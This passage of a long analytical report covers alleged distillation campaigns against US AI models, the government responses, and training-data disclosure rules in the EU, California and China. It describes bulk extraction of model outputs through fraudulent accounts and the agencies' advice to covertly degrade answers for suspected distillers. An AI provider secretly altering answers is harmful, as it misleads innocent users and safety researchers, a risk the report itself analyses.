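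This reply works against a company that lies to get an account, but not against the start-up that downloaded Nadia's file, which deceived nobody and agreed to no terms. The argument about broken terms also applies to AI companies when they collect text from websites whose terms forbid it. They can answer that their own customers actively accept the terms, while a crawler may only visit a public page. US courts take that difference seriously, but it justifies enforcing a contract against a customer, not treating everyone who trains on a model's outputs as a thief.

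## Reported distillation campaigns and the government response

OpenAI began raising concerns about distillation privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In 2026, American companies and agencies publicly accused six Chinese developers of distillation. Courts have not settled whether training a model on another model's answers is unlawful. An accuser also has to show four things, and the public evidence for each is weaker than for the one before: that someone collected a model's answers in bulk, that a particular company was responsible, that the company trained a model on those answers, and that the training made a substantial difference.

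### The companies' accusations

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Its most specific claim, quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, was that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect US models' outputs for distillation. OpenAI was more cautious about whether this had led to distillation, describing evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts" to distil its models (Defense One, 2026). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

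Anthropic followed on 23 February with figures. It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence linking the company to the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
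| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing of product plans |

These are large numbers for post-training data. MiniMax had about 14 times as many exchanges as there are prompts in the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set. DeepSeek had about a sixth as many exchanges as that set has prompts, and less than 1 percent of the total Anthropic reported. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers, which produces rewards for reinforcement learning rather than text to imitate.

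Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions but didn't publish the logs, so outsiders can't check its claims. Even complete logs would only show who requested the answers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so an engineer there who used it only for help with her own code would also have broken its rules. US agencies later reported that MiniMax had used Claude's coding tool for ordinary software development as well as for distillation.

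Anthropic has the most evidence about MiniMax, because it detected the traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests an organised effort to collect the newest model's answers, though Anthropic still had to infer how MiniMax used them.

Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Lawfare had earlier reported Google's February example, which was much smaller, at 100,000 queries to Gemini.

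On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Johnson (2026) points out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew this. Moonshot didn't reply to Johnson's request for comment. Because Fable had come out only recently, its answers are unlikely to have made up much of K3's pretraining corpus, but they could have shaped its post-training.

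### The White House memorandum and proposed sanctions

Anthropic had urged governments to act. It argued that distillation weakens export controls on chips by letting companies acquire abilities without developing them, and that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. The second argument is plausible if a distiller collects coding answers and few refusals, but the distilled model's behaviour also depends on any safety training its developer adds.

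Kratsios set out the government's position on 23 April in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists the government's four commitments: to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Kratsios didn't name any companies. He accepted that distilled models don't fully replicate the originals, though they can perform comparably on some benchmarks at lower cost. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objects that he specified no enforcement mechanism and ignored the role of advanced chips.

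Congress was already considering sanctions. On 15 April, Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), also known as H.R. 8283. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 after a session on 22 April. The amended bill would have the government act in stages:

1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department would identify foreign entities that had extracted capabilities from closed American models or supplied fraudulent accounts for doing so.
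2. The government would publish a list of attackers, and the department would update its assessment every year for three years.
3. A committee of officials would vote on adding those entities to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it.
4. The president could, but wouldn't have to, block their property under emergency economic powers.

In June, Huizenga offered the same text as an amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33, a larger House bill. Neither the original bill nor the amendment had become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass the act and put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List.

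Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports the bill partly because the bill's assessments would create a public record, whereas the debate has relied on disclosures by the affected companies. The Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026) reports the opposite worry, that the government could put companies on the list largely on the word of their American competitors. Critics also think the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These terms differ between companies and change often, so an AI company could widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting its own terms. They suggest requiring deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, as well as a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

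IAPS would make the bill stricter by amending it to treat the identified entities as having engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft. The government could then use another sanctions law without a court first deciding whether a model's answers can reveal a trade secret.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions. In October, two representatives introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The bill would direct NIST, the US standards institute, to write voluntary guidance for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models.

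### The September advisory and its dates

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed government accusation on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They listed the American models each company had used, but didn't say how they had established this.

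Some of the details can't be right as written. The agencies said that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Most of the twelve came out later:

| American model on the DeepSeek list | Public release | Available before R1 came out? | Available by the end of June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
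| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI model. They probably refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

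The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, so GPT-5 could have contributed to V3.2. But that would mean the campaign didn't end in mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still can't explain the performance of the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous.

The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. The agencies said MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2. But MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so it could only have used Gemini 3 Pro to improve a later version, such as M2.1. The dates for StepFun fit. These errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details without other evidence, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

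The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and train on its answers without an OpenAI account, so its inclusion isn't evidence of unauthorised access. The list also counts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, Google's nickname for it, as two models. The length of the list is therefore not a reliable measure of wrongdoing.

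The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's V3 report had already stated that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research or experiments with data. Fees for model answers would have added little. At $15 per million output tokens, Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet models in 2025, ten billion tokens would cost about $150,000. The larger saving would come from not having to develop the teacher model's abilities independently, which the agencies did not estimate.

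### What Chinese papers document

Chinese researchers have described distilling American models in their own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records for an investigation that AsiaOne republished as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. The team used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan later used plans generated by GPT-4o to train a small model to coordinate AI agents.

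These papers are better evidence of training than account records are, because the researchers described what they did with the answers. The practice also occurs outside China. The Tülu 3 project, led by an American institute, used GPT-4o to write prompts and answers. The papers don't show that Alibaba or anyone else built a leading model mainly from the outputs of American models.

A separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train specialised systems. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports similar findings from dozens of papers. These findings support the claim that distilled abilities reach the Chinese military, but do not show that the six companies in the advisory supplied them.

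StepFun's public fine-tuning dataset can't show whether that company used American outputs, since its card names no teacher model.

### Models that name themselves after a rival

People often suspect distillation when a model gives a competitor's name as its own. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of distillation, because a language model has no independent knowledge of who made it. Many conversations posted online include the words "I am ChatGPT", and a developer can pick them up from a web crawl, or from a public dataset several steps removed from the original chat, without sending OpenAI a request.

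American models have also responded as though they were another company's product. In December 2023, xAI's Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy, and an xAI engineer said the company had accidentally picked up ChatGPT outputs from the web. The same month, Google's Gemini identified itself to some Chinese users as a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu.

An invented example shows how little such a slip should change anyone's mind. Suppose that 60 percent of models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes use its name, as do 40 percent of models that merely learned from the web. Someone who starts out thinking that distillation is as likely as not should then conclude that its probability is

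$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.6$$

A model that identifies itself correctly could still have been distilled from another model, since the distiller can delete every mention of that model, the teacher, from the training data. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the teacher's text, could be more informative, but Anthropic didn't cite one in its February report.

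### How much distillation mattered

The three agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much a company wanted the data, but it doesn't measure whether the data improved its model, or by how much. Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledged in the spring that the public record didn't yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. The advisory added more names and models, but no measurement of how much distillation contributed.

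AsiaOne reports that a US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in the answer, because the official's view supports the case for sanctions and the other view gives Chinese engineers more credit.

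A developer could directly measure how much answers from American models contribute by training two versions of a model, one with those answers and one without. The nearest public comparison is in DeepSeek's R1 paper. The researchers trained a large model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without giving it worked solutions to imitate, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. A company can therefore produce strong reasoning without copying a teacher model's solutions during reinforcement learning, although the base model may already have learned from ChatGPT text on the web.

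In the same paper, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0 percent on the exam, while one of the same size trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6 percent. Distillation may therefore matter more for a company's small models than for its largest one. R1 is DeepSeek's own model, so the result doesn't measure how much DeepSeek gained from American models.

In its 2025 replies to reviewers for the journal *Nature*, DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had worked on an open reproduction of DeepSeek's R1, told the journal that he couldn't be certain, but he thought other laboratories' results suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. In April 2026 congressional testimony, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, called R1 the product of a distillation attack and noted that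 DeepSeek's paper described using external data. That description doesn't establish distillation, because "external data" could also mean web pages or public datasets.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly forbade researchers to distil competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Several smaller companies that Anthropic later accused of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance. This is consistent with distillation giving them an advantage, but the comparison is rough because the companies also differ in staff, chips and priorities. ByteDance also told The Verge in December 2023 that it had itself used GPT-generated data early in a model project and removed it around the middle of that year.

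### The Chinese government's response

When the White House published NSTM-4, the Chinese embassy called its claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In talks with US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

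That defence doesn't address the alleged fraudulent accounts. American officials don't object to distillation itself, and Kratsios praised its use in making smaller, more efficient models in the same statement in which he accused Moonshot.

The documents Reuters reviewed show that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models. The US agencies think the Chinese government is probably aware of particular campaigns, but the documents are evidence only of a general policy. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the accusations as part of a longer American narrative about stolen technology and predicts that they will be used to justify further export controls.

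### Altering answers for suspected distillers

The agencies advised AI companies to detect suspicious use, share information with one another and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the answers would be less useful as training data. Anthropic had already announced it was developing countermeasures to make outputs less useful for distillation without degrading legitimate customers' experience.

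Providers have difficulty identifying which customers are distilling their models. Anthropic acknowledges that a typical distillation prompt can look harmless alone, and that the pattern becomes clear only across many requests and coordinated accounts. Academic evaluations and automated software tests also involve large numbers of similar prompts, and such tests are the suspected cause of the unconfirmed accusation described earlier.

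Even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people when distillers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 900 distillers and 9,990 other customers, so about 11 in 12 flagged accounts are innocent. If the provider cut the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent, only about one in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but a provider would need to know its own figures before it altered anyone's answers.

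A company whose account has been suspended knows it and can appeal, but a customer who receives slightly worse code or a less reliable medical summary may blame the model or not notice. A safety researcher could unknowingly publish test results for an altered version of the model that ordinary users never see. The measure might also fail to stop distillers, since the agencies report that they already check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of countermeasures.

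A provider can respond with less risk by openly limiting an account, asking the customer for more information or withholding detailed reasoning, none of which makes the final answer wrong. The agencies' recommendation doesn't distinguish between removing useful detail and introducing errors. If a wrongly suspected customer puts altered answers in a public dataset, as Nadia did with her science answers, other developers may train on the errors without knowing that the provider introduced them.

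## Disclosure rules and what companies have disclosed

Accusations of distillation would be easier to check if developers had to name the models that generated their training data. The EU now requires this in many cases, in a public summary of a model's training content. California requires a public statement from more companies, but they don't have to name any model that generated their data. China's standards cover data safety and annotators' work, and companies there are accountable mainly to the authorities.

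### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the European market, even an open-source one, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content. Providers fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning.

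The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers that don't comply can be fined up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether the training data contained a particular work.

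The form splits post-training data among several sections. A provider answers yes or no to whether it trained on users' interactions with the model and whether it trained on data from its other services, and then describes the services. For synthetic data, it must name any general-purpose models on the market that it used, whether for distillation or for judging answers in reinforcement learning, and give some information about any other models it used. Human preference data goes under "other sources", where the provider describes in a few sentences any datasets that it paid people to label. The form has no questions about how many people took part, what guidelines they followed or how often they agreed.

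Some post-training data can go almost entirely unreported on the form. A provider has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data used for that medium, such as text. A developer that trains on 5 trillion tokens of public text datasets would have to name only those with more than 150 billion tokens. OpenThoughts3 has about 10 billion, so the developer wouldn't have to name it. The Commission also tells providers to report public synthetic datasets in the section on public datasets, where they don't have to name the model that generated the data. A developer that downloads a public dataset of Claude's answers could therefore complete the form without mentioning Claude, while one that requested the same answers itself would have to name it.

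The form also does not show how much post-training data a developer used. The developer selects a single size band for all its text data combined, and the highest band starts at 10 trillion tokens. A developer in that band ticks the same box whether it fine-tuned on 10 million tokens or 40 billion.

A company that modifies someone else's model needs its own summary only if the change makes the company a provider in its own right. Ordinary fine-tuning falls well below the computation threshold that Afdideh and colleagues discuss. A developer that continues to train its own model must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary.

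### The code of practice and the regulator's file

The EU also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) notes that providers must publish the summary even if they don't sign the code. Meta, for example, refused to sign but has published summaries for its Muse models.

The most useful part of the code for post-training data is a documentation form that signatories fill in for regulators. It covers the methods and resources used to annotate data and the models used to generate synthetic data. The AI Act requires most providers to keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they selected it, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. The office can therefore learn more than the public about a company's annotators and the models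 that generate its synthetic data, although it receives descriptions rather than the datasets.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system released to Californians since the start of 2022. The law defines training to include fine-tuning and covers anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. It has no computation threshold, so a start-up that fine-tunes an open model for a public chatbot may have to post a summary in California even if the EU does not require one.

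The developer has to list twelve kinds of information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the types of labels, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. A preference judgement is arguably a label, so the law probably covers preference data. For synthetic data, the developer has to disclose only whether it used any, and it may explain why. The law defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. The Alpaca dataset, which was generated from 175 human-written examples, fits this definition well, but a teacher model's answers to a list of contest questions fit it less well.

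AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own, but California's attorney general could probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In December 2025, xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it took trade secrets without compensation and forced the company to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had described its secrets too generally. That ruling was preliminary and didn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

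### China's standards

China has two national standards on the subject, both issued on 25 April 2025 and in effect since 1 November 2025. GB/T 45652-2025 sets security requirements for pretraining and fine-tuning data, and GB/T 45674-2025 sets them for annotation. Both standards are recommended rather than compulsory, as the prefix "GB/T" indicates.

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services set binding rules for companies that offer these services to the public. Companies must use data from lawful sources, write clear annotation rules, train their annotators and check samples of their work. Regulators can also require them to explain the source, size and type of their training data.

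Under TC260-003 (2024), an earlier technical document from the committee behind the standards, providers should avoid any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful, which includes prohibited political content. The same person shouldn't both label and review data in one task, and a reviewer should approve every safety label. Chinese regulators can therefore ask how annotators work, which the EU's public form doesn't cover. The standards don't require companies to publish this information.

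| | EU public summary | EU technical documentation | California's AB 2013 | China's standards and Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training data covered | Chats, synthetic data, human-labelled data | All training data | Fine-tuning data, labels, use of synthetic data | Fine-tuning data and annotation |
| Level of detail | Yes/no answers, short descriptions, names of some teacher models | Sources, selection and cleaning methods; annotation and teacher models under the code | High-level summary with twelve items | Sources, size, types and annotation rules |
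| Who sees it | The public | AI Office, on request | The public | Regulators |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | None in the law itself; probably up to $2,500 per violation under another law | Warnings, orders to correct or suspend the service, penalties under data and security laws |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 use the same form but disclose different information.

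| | OpenAI, 2 September 2026 | Anthropic, 23 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Not mentioned | "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" |
| Users' interactions with the model | No | Yes |
| Data from other services | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Yes |
| Teacher models | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models | Unnamed language, vision-language and speech-to-text models, including unreleased Anthropic models |
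| Work by hired people | Data made by OpenAI and its vendors, some of it by experienced professionals | Not described |

OpenAI probably answered "No" on users' interactions because it took the question to cover only GPT-6 Astra, which the public couldn't use until its release, and not the earlier models people used in ChatGPT. On that reading, a company could answer "No" for almost any new model, however many chats with its predecessors were used to train it. Anthropic answered "Yes" to the same question, explaining that it may use chats and coding sessions from users who send feedback or allow training, as well as data from its employees' work with internal models.

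OpenAI was more open about its teacher models, but it didn't name the third-party ones. It called them "specialized", which may mean it doesn't consider them general-purpose models and so doesn't think it has to name them. Readers can't tell whether any of them came from a competitor. Anthropic's answer is harder to reconcile with the form, because it listed only types of model in the space for naming general-purpose models already on the market.

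Anthropic acknowledged using preference data but didn't explain whether people or models made the judgements, how many judgements there were, or what instructions the judges followed. Some of the data that vendors made for OpenAI may also be preference data, but OpenAI's description is too general to confirm this.

OpenAI applies its summary to GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but the summary describes only training data collected no later than 6 August. If OpenAI trains a later release on newer chats or new vendor data, the Commission's rules may require it to update the summary.

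### How other developers compare

*GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list kept by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counts 80 published summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but for which the researchers could find none. It also cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The French company PleIAs received an A+ on both measures for its Baguettotron and Monad models. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both. Small, open projects hold most of the top places, so detailed disclosure is possible, though these projects have fewer secrets to protect.

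OpenAI also scored higher than Anthropic on individual parts of the form. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic 45 percent for transparency about user data and 51 percent for synthetic and other data. The lab's *GPT-5.5* gives OpenAI 74 and 93 percent for that earlier model. These scores measure how clearly and fully a company filled in the form. The researchers have no access to the training data, so a false but detailed answer could score well.

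The answers to the yes/no questions are even less informative. A table by the blogger Kieran Maynard shows that Meta, OpenAI and xAI each answered "Yes" for all six categories of data source, including user data and synthetic data. The Polish project SpeakLeash answered "No" for user data and for private third-party data. The answers can therefore identify a developer that avoids a kind of data, but they don't distinguish between the large companies.

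Enforcement seems to have prompted some companies to publish summaries. In late 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief descriptions of training data for their new models, far less than the template required. The rules require a summary by the day a model goes on the market. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. In early August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The lab's current list also includes DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent.

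The lab had difficulty finding many of the summaries, some of which were several links away from the model's main page. It also objects to phrases such as "may use", which don't make clear whether a company used the data for a particular model. OpenAI uses this wording for chats, writing that it "may use interactions to train our models, including GPT-6 Astra".

California's law has produced similar results. The first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and avoided details of individual datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). This may be lawful, since AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that Anthropic's statement appeared to be written entirely by AI and that the leading companies aren't taking the law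 seriously. His evidence is the statement's style, which doesn't show whether its contents are accurate.

A voluntary disclosure can also be precise about one stage of training but omit a more relevant one. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's explanation that some web pages in its data contained many answers from OpenAI models. DeepSeek added that it hadn't intentionally included OpenAI's synthetic data in the "cooldown", the last part of pretraining. This explanation is about pretraining and leaves open whether DeepSeek used such data in fine-tuning, where distillation usually takes place.

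### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The companies' record looks no better on a more demanding test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern data. For each way of acquiring data, including chats, paid human work and synthetic data, a developer has to disclose its five main sources. Other indicators cover matters that the EU form leaves out, such as the instructions given to data workers.

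Companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100 on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Training data was among the least transparent subjects, and companies tended to score poorly on how they acquired data and on its properties. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models, so outsiders can't rule out the kind of contamination found in public datasets.

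The average fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies, but some developers also stopped publishing facts that they had disclosed before. Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they revealed more about topics such as usage policies, so little openness about data can be attributed to the code. The index came out in December 2025, before the AI Office could enforce the summary requirement.

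### AB 412 and the problem of identifying owners

AB 412, a bill that the California Assembly passed in June 2025, would go further. It would require developers to document the copyrighted works they know they used in training and to answer copyright owners who ask whether a work was included. Owners who did not get a proper answer could sue.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in 2025 that developers couldn't comply with the bill because nobody has a complete list of copyrighted works that a computer could compare with a training set. The Copyright Office's records often don't include the text of a work, and a web page may not show who owns its contents. The EFF also warned that only the largest companies could afford to try, so the bill would protect them from smaller competitors.

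This objection is strong for text collected from the web but much weaker for data made to order. A vendor has to know which contractor wrote an answer in order to pay her, and usually has a contract that transfers her rights. A developer that generates synthetic data can store the model's name and the prompt with each record. A chat service usually knows which account a conversation came from, unless it has separated the two for privacy reasons.

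A developer may know who made a record without knowing who owns the words in it. ROSS's commissioned memos drew on Thomson Reuters' headnotes, and users and models can also repeat other people's text. The EFF's objection is still partly valid for such text. But searching 40 billion tokens of fine-tuning data for an owner's text would take about 1/250 of the work of searching 10 trillion tokens of web text.

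Makers and owners are hardest to identify for public datasets. A developer that downloads a mixture built from eight generations of earlier datasets may be unable to identify either. A workable law could require developers to record the maker or teacher model of any data they commission or generate from now on, and to list the public datasets they download. AB 412 would give copyright owners more information than that, but it would reveal little about post-training data that nobody owns, such as a model's answers to arithmetic questions.

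### Reporting datasets and checking vendors' customers

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) suggest in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* that developers above a certain threshold, and the vendors that supply them, should disclose their pretraining and post-training datasets to a government auditor instead of describing them to the public. They would submit information on size, sources, composition and filtering through a secure platform. The threshold would spare small companies, but one based on training cost would also miss a cheap fine-tuning run that removed a large model's refusals.

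They also propose "know your customer" checks like those in banking. A vendor would have to verify who was buying large amounts of data or sensitive data, and keep a record for the government. The checks are meant to stop anyone from secretly acquiring data that could give a model dangerous abilities.

For custom work, vendors would probably learn little from the checks, since they already know whom they are billing, even if their contractors may not. The main change would be that the government could also find out who the client is. The checks would matter more for sales of ready-made datasets, where a buyer could use a shell company. They wouldn't cover free downloads. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that developers could generate synthetic data secretly, without buying anything from a vendor. To cover this, the government would have to extend the checks to companies that sell access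 to models, but Anthropic's reports of fraudulent accounts suggest that determined customers could evade them.

### Trade secrets and confidential disclosure

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping some of this information secret. Leading developers can all crawl the same web, so they compete partly through the data they commission. Experts may have spent months writing a checklist for grading financial analyses, which a competitor could copy in minutes. The Commission accepted part of this argument, and its template doesn't require companies to disclose the exact mix of sources.

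The trade-secret case for withholding information is weaker for basic facts. A competitor gains little from learning that GPT-5.5 wrote some of GPT-6 Astra's training data, or that people rather than models judged a set of answers. Companies may also stay vague because naming a competitor's model as a teacher could mean admitting to a breach of contract.

Confidential disclosure would let a regulator examine material that a company can't safely publish. An evaluator with the datasets could search for benchmark questions, count the labels that came from models and read the instructions given to annotators. A public summary allows none of these checks. The regulator would need skilled staff and very good security, because it would hold valuable data from several competitors. The files would also include users' chats, so privacy law would limit what companies could hand over. An evaluator could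 reduce both problems by examining the data on the company's own computers.

The evaluator would still have to confirm that the company had shown it the data actually used in training. Researchers are developing cryptographic proofs for this purpose. A confidential report also doesn't help people outside the regulator's office. Jonas couldn't use it to find out whether his cardiologist's letter had entered a training set, nor could the developer of a teacher model use it to learn that someone had copied the model's answers. The public therefore still needs to know which teacher models were used, what kinds of human work were involved and roughly how much of each kind of data there was. The records and guidelines themselves could go only to the evaluator.

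## What theory predicts about flaws passing between models

A model's flaws may pass to any student model trained on its outputs, which is one reason to disclose which model wrote a training set. This could happen in three ways. The student can copy errors in the teacher model's text. Models that learn from earlier models' outputs can also lose variety and accuracy over several generations, which is called model collapse. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait, such as a preference for owls, from statistical patterns in data unrelated to the trait.

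| Route | What passes | Generations needed | Could a careful reader notice it in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied errors | Wrong answers and bad habits | One | Yes |
| Model collapse | Growing error, loss of rare content | Usually several | Only by comparing whole datasets |
| Subliminal learning | A trait of the teacher | One | Not from the content |

### Copied errors

The fine-tuning loss on text sampled from the teacher is smallest, on average, when the student gives every next token the same probability as the teacher. Training therefore pushes the student to make the same mistakes as the teacher, just as often. If a teacher answered the earlier question about the discounted rail ticket with 72 euros instead of 75 one time in ten, a student that imitated it perfectly would also do so one time in ten.

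A developer who kept only the teacher's most frequent answer to each question would remove this error, because the teacher usually gives the correct answer. But if the teacher gave the same wrong answer to a question six times in ten, this rule would keep only the wrong answer. Checking answers against a known solution avoids that problem, but a judge model that makes the same mistake as the teacher would approve the wrong answer.

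In practice, student models imitate their teachers imperfectly. They train on a limited number of examples, they are often smaller than the teacher, and knowledge from their own pretraining can correct some errors and add others.

### Model collapse

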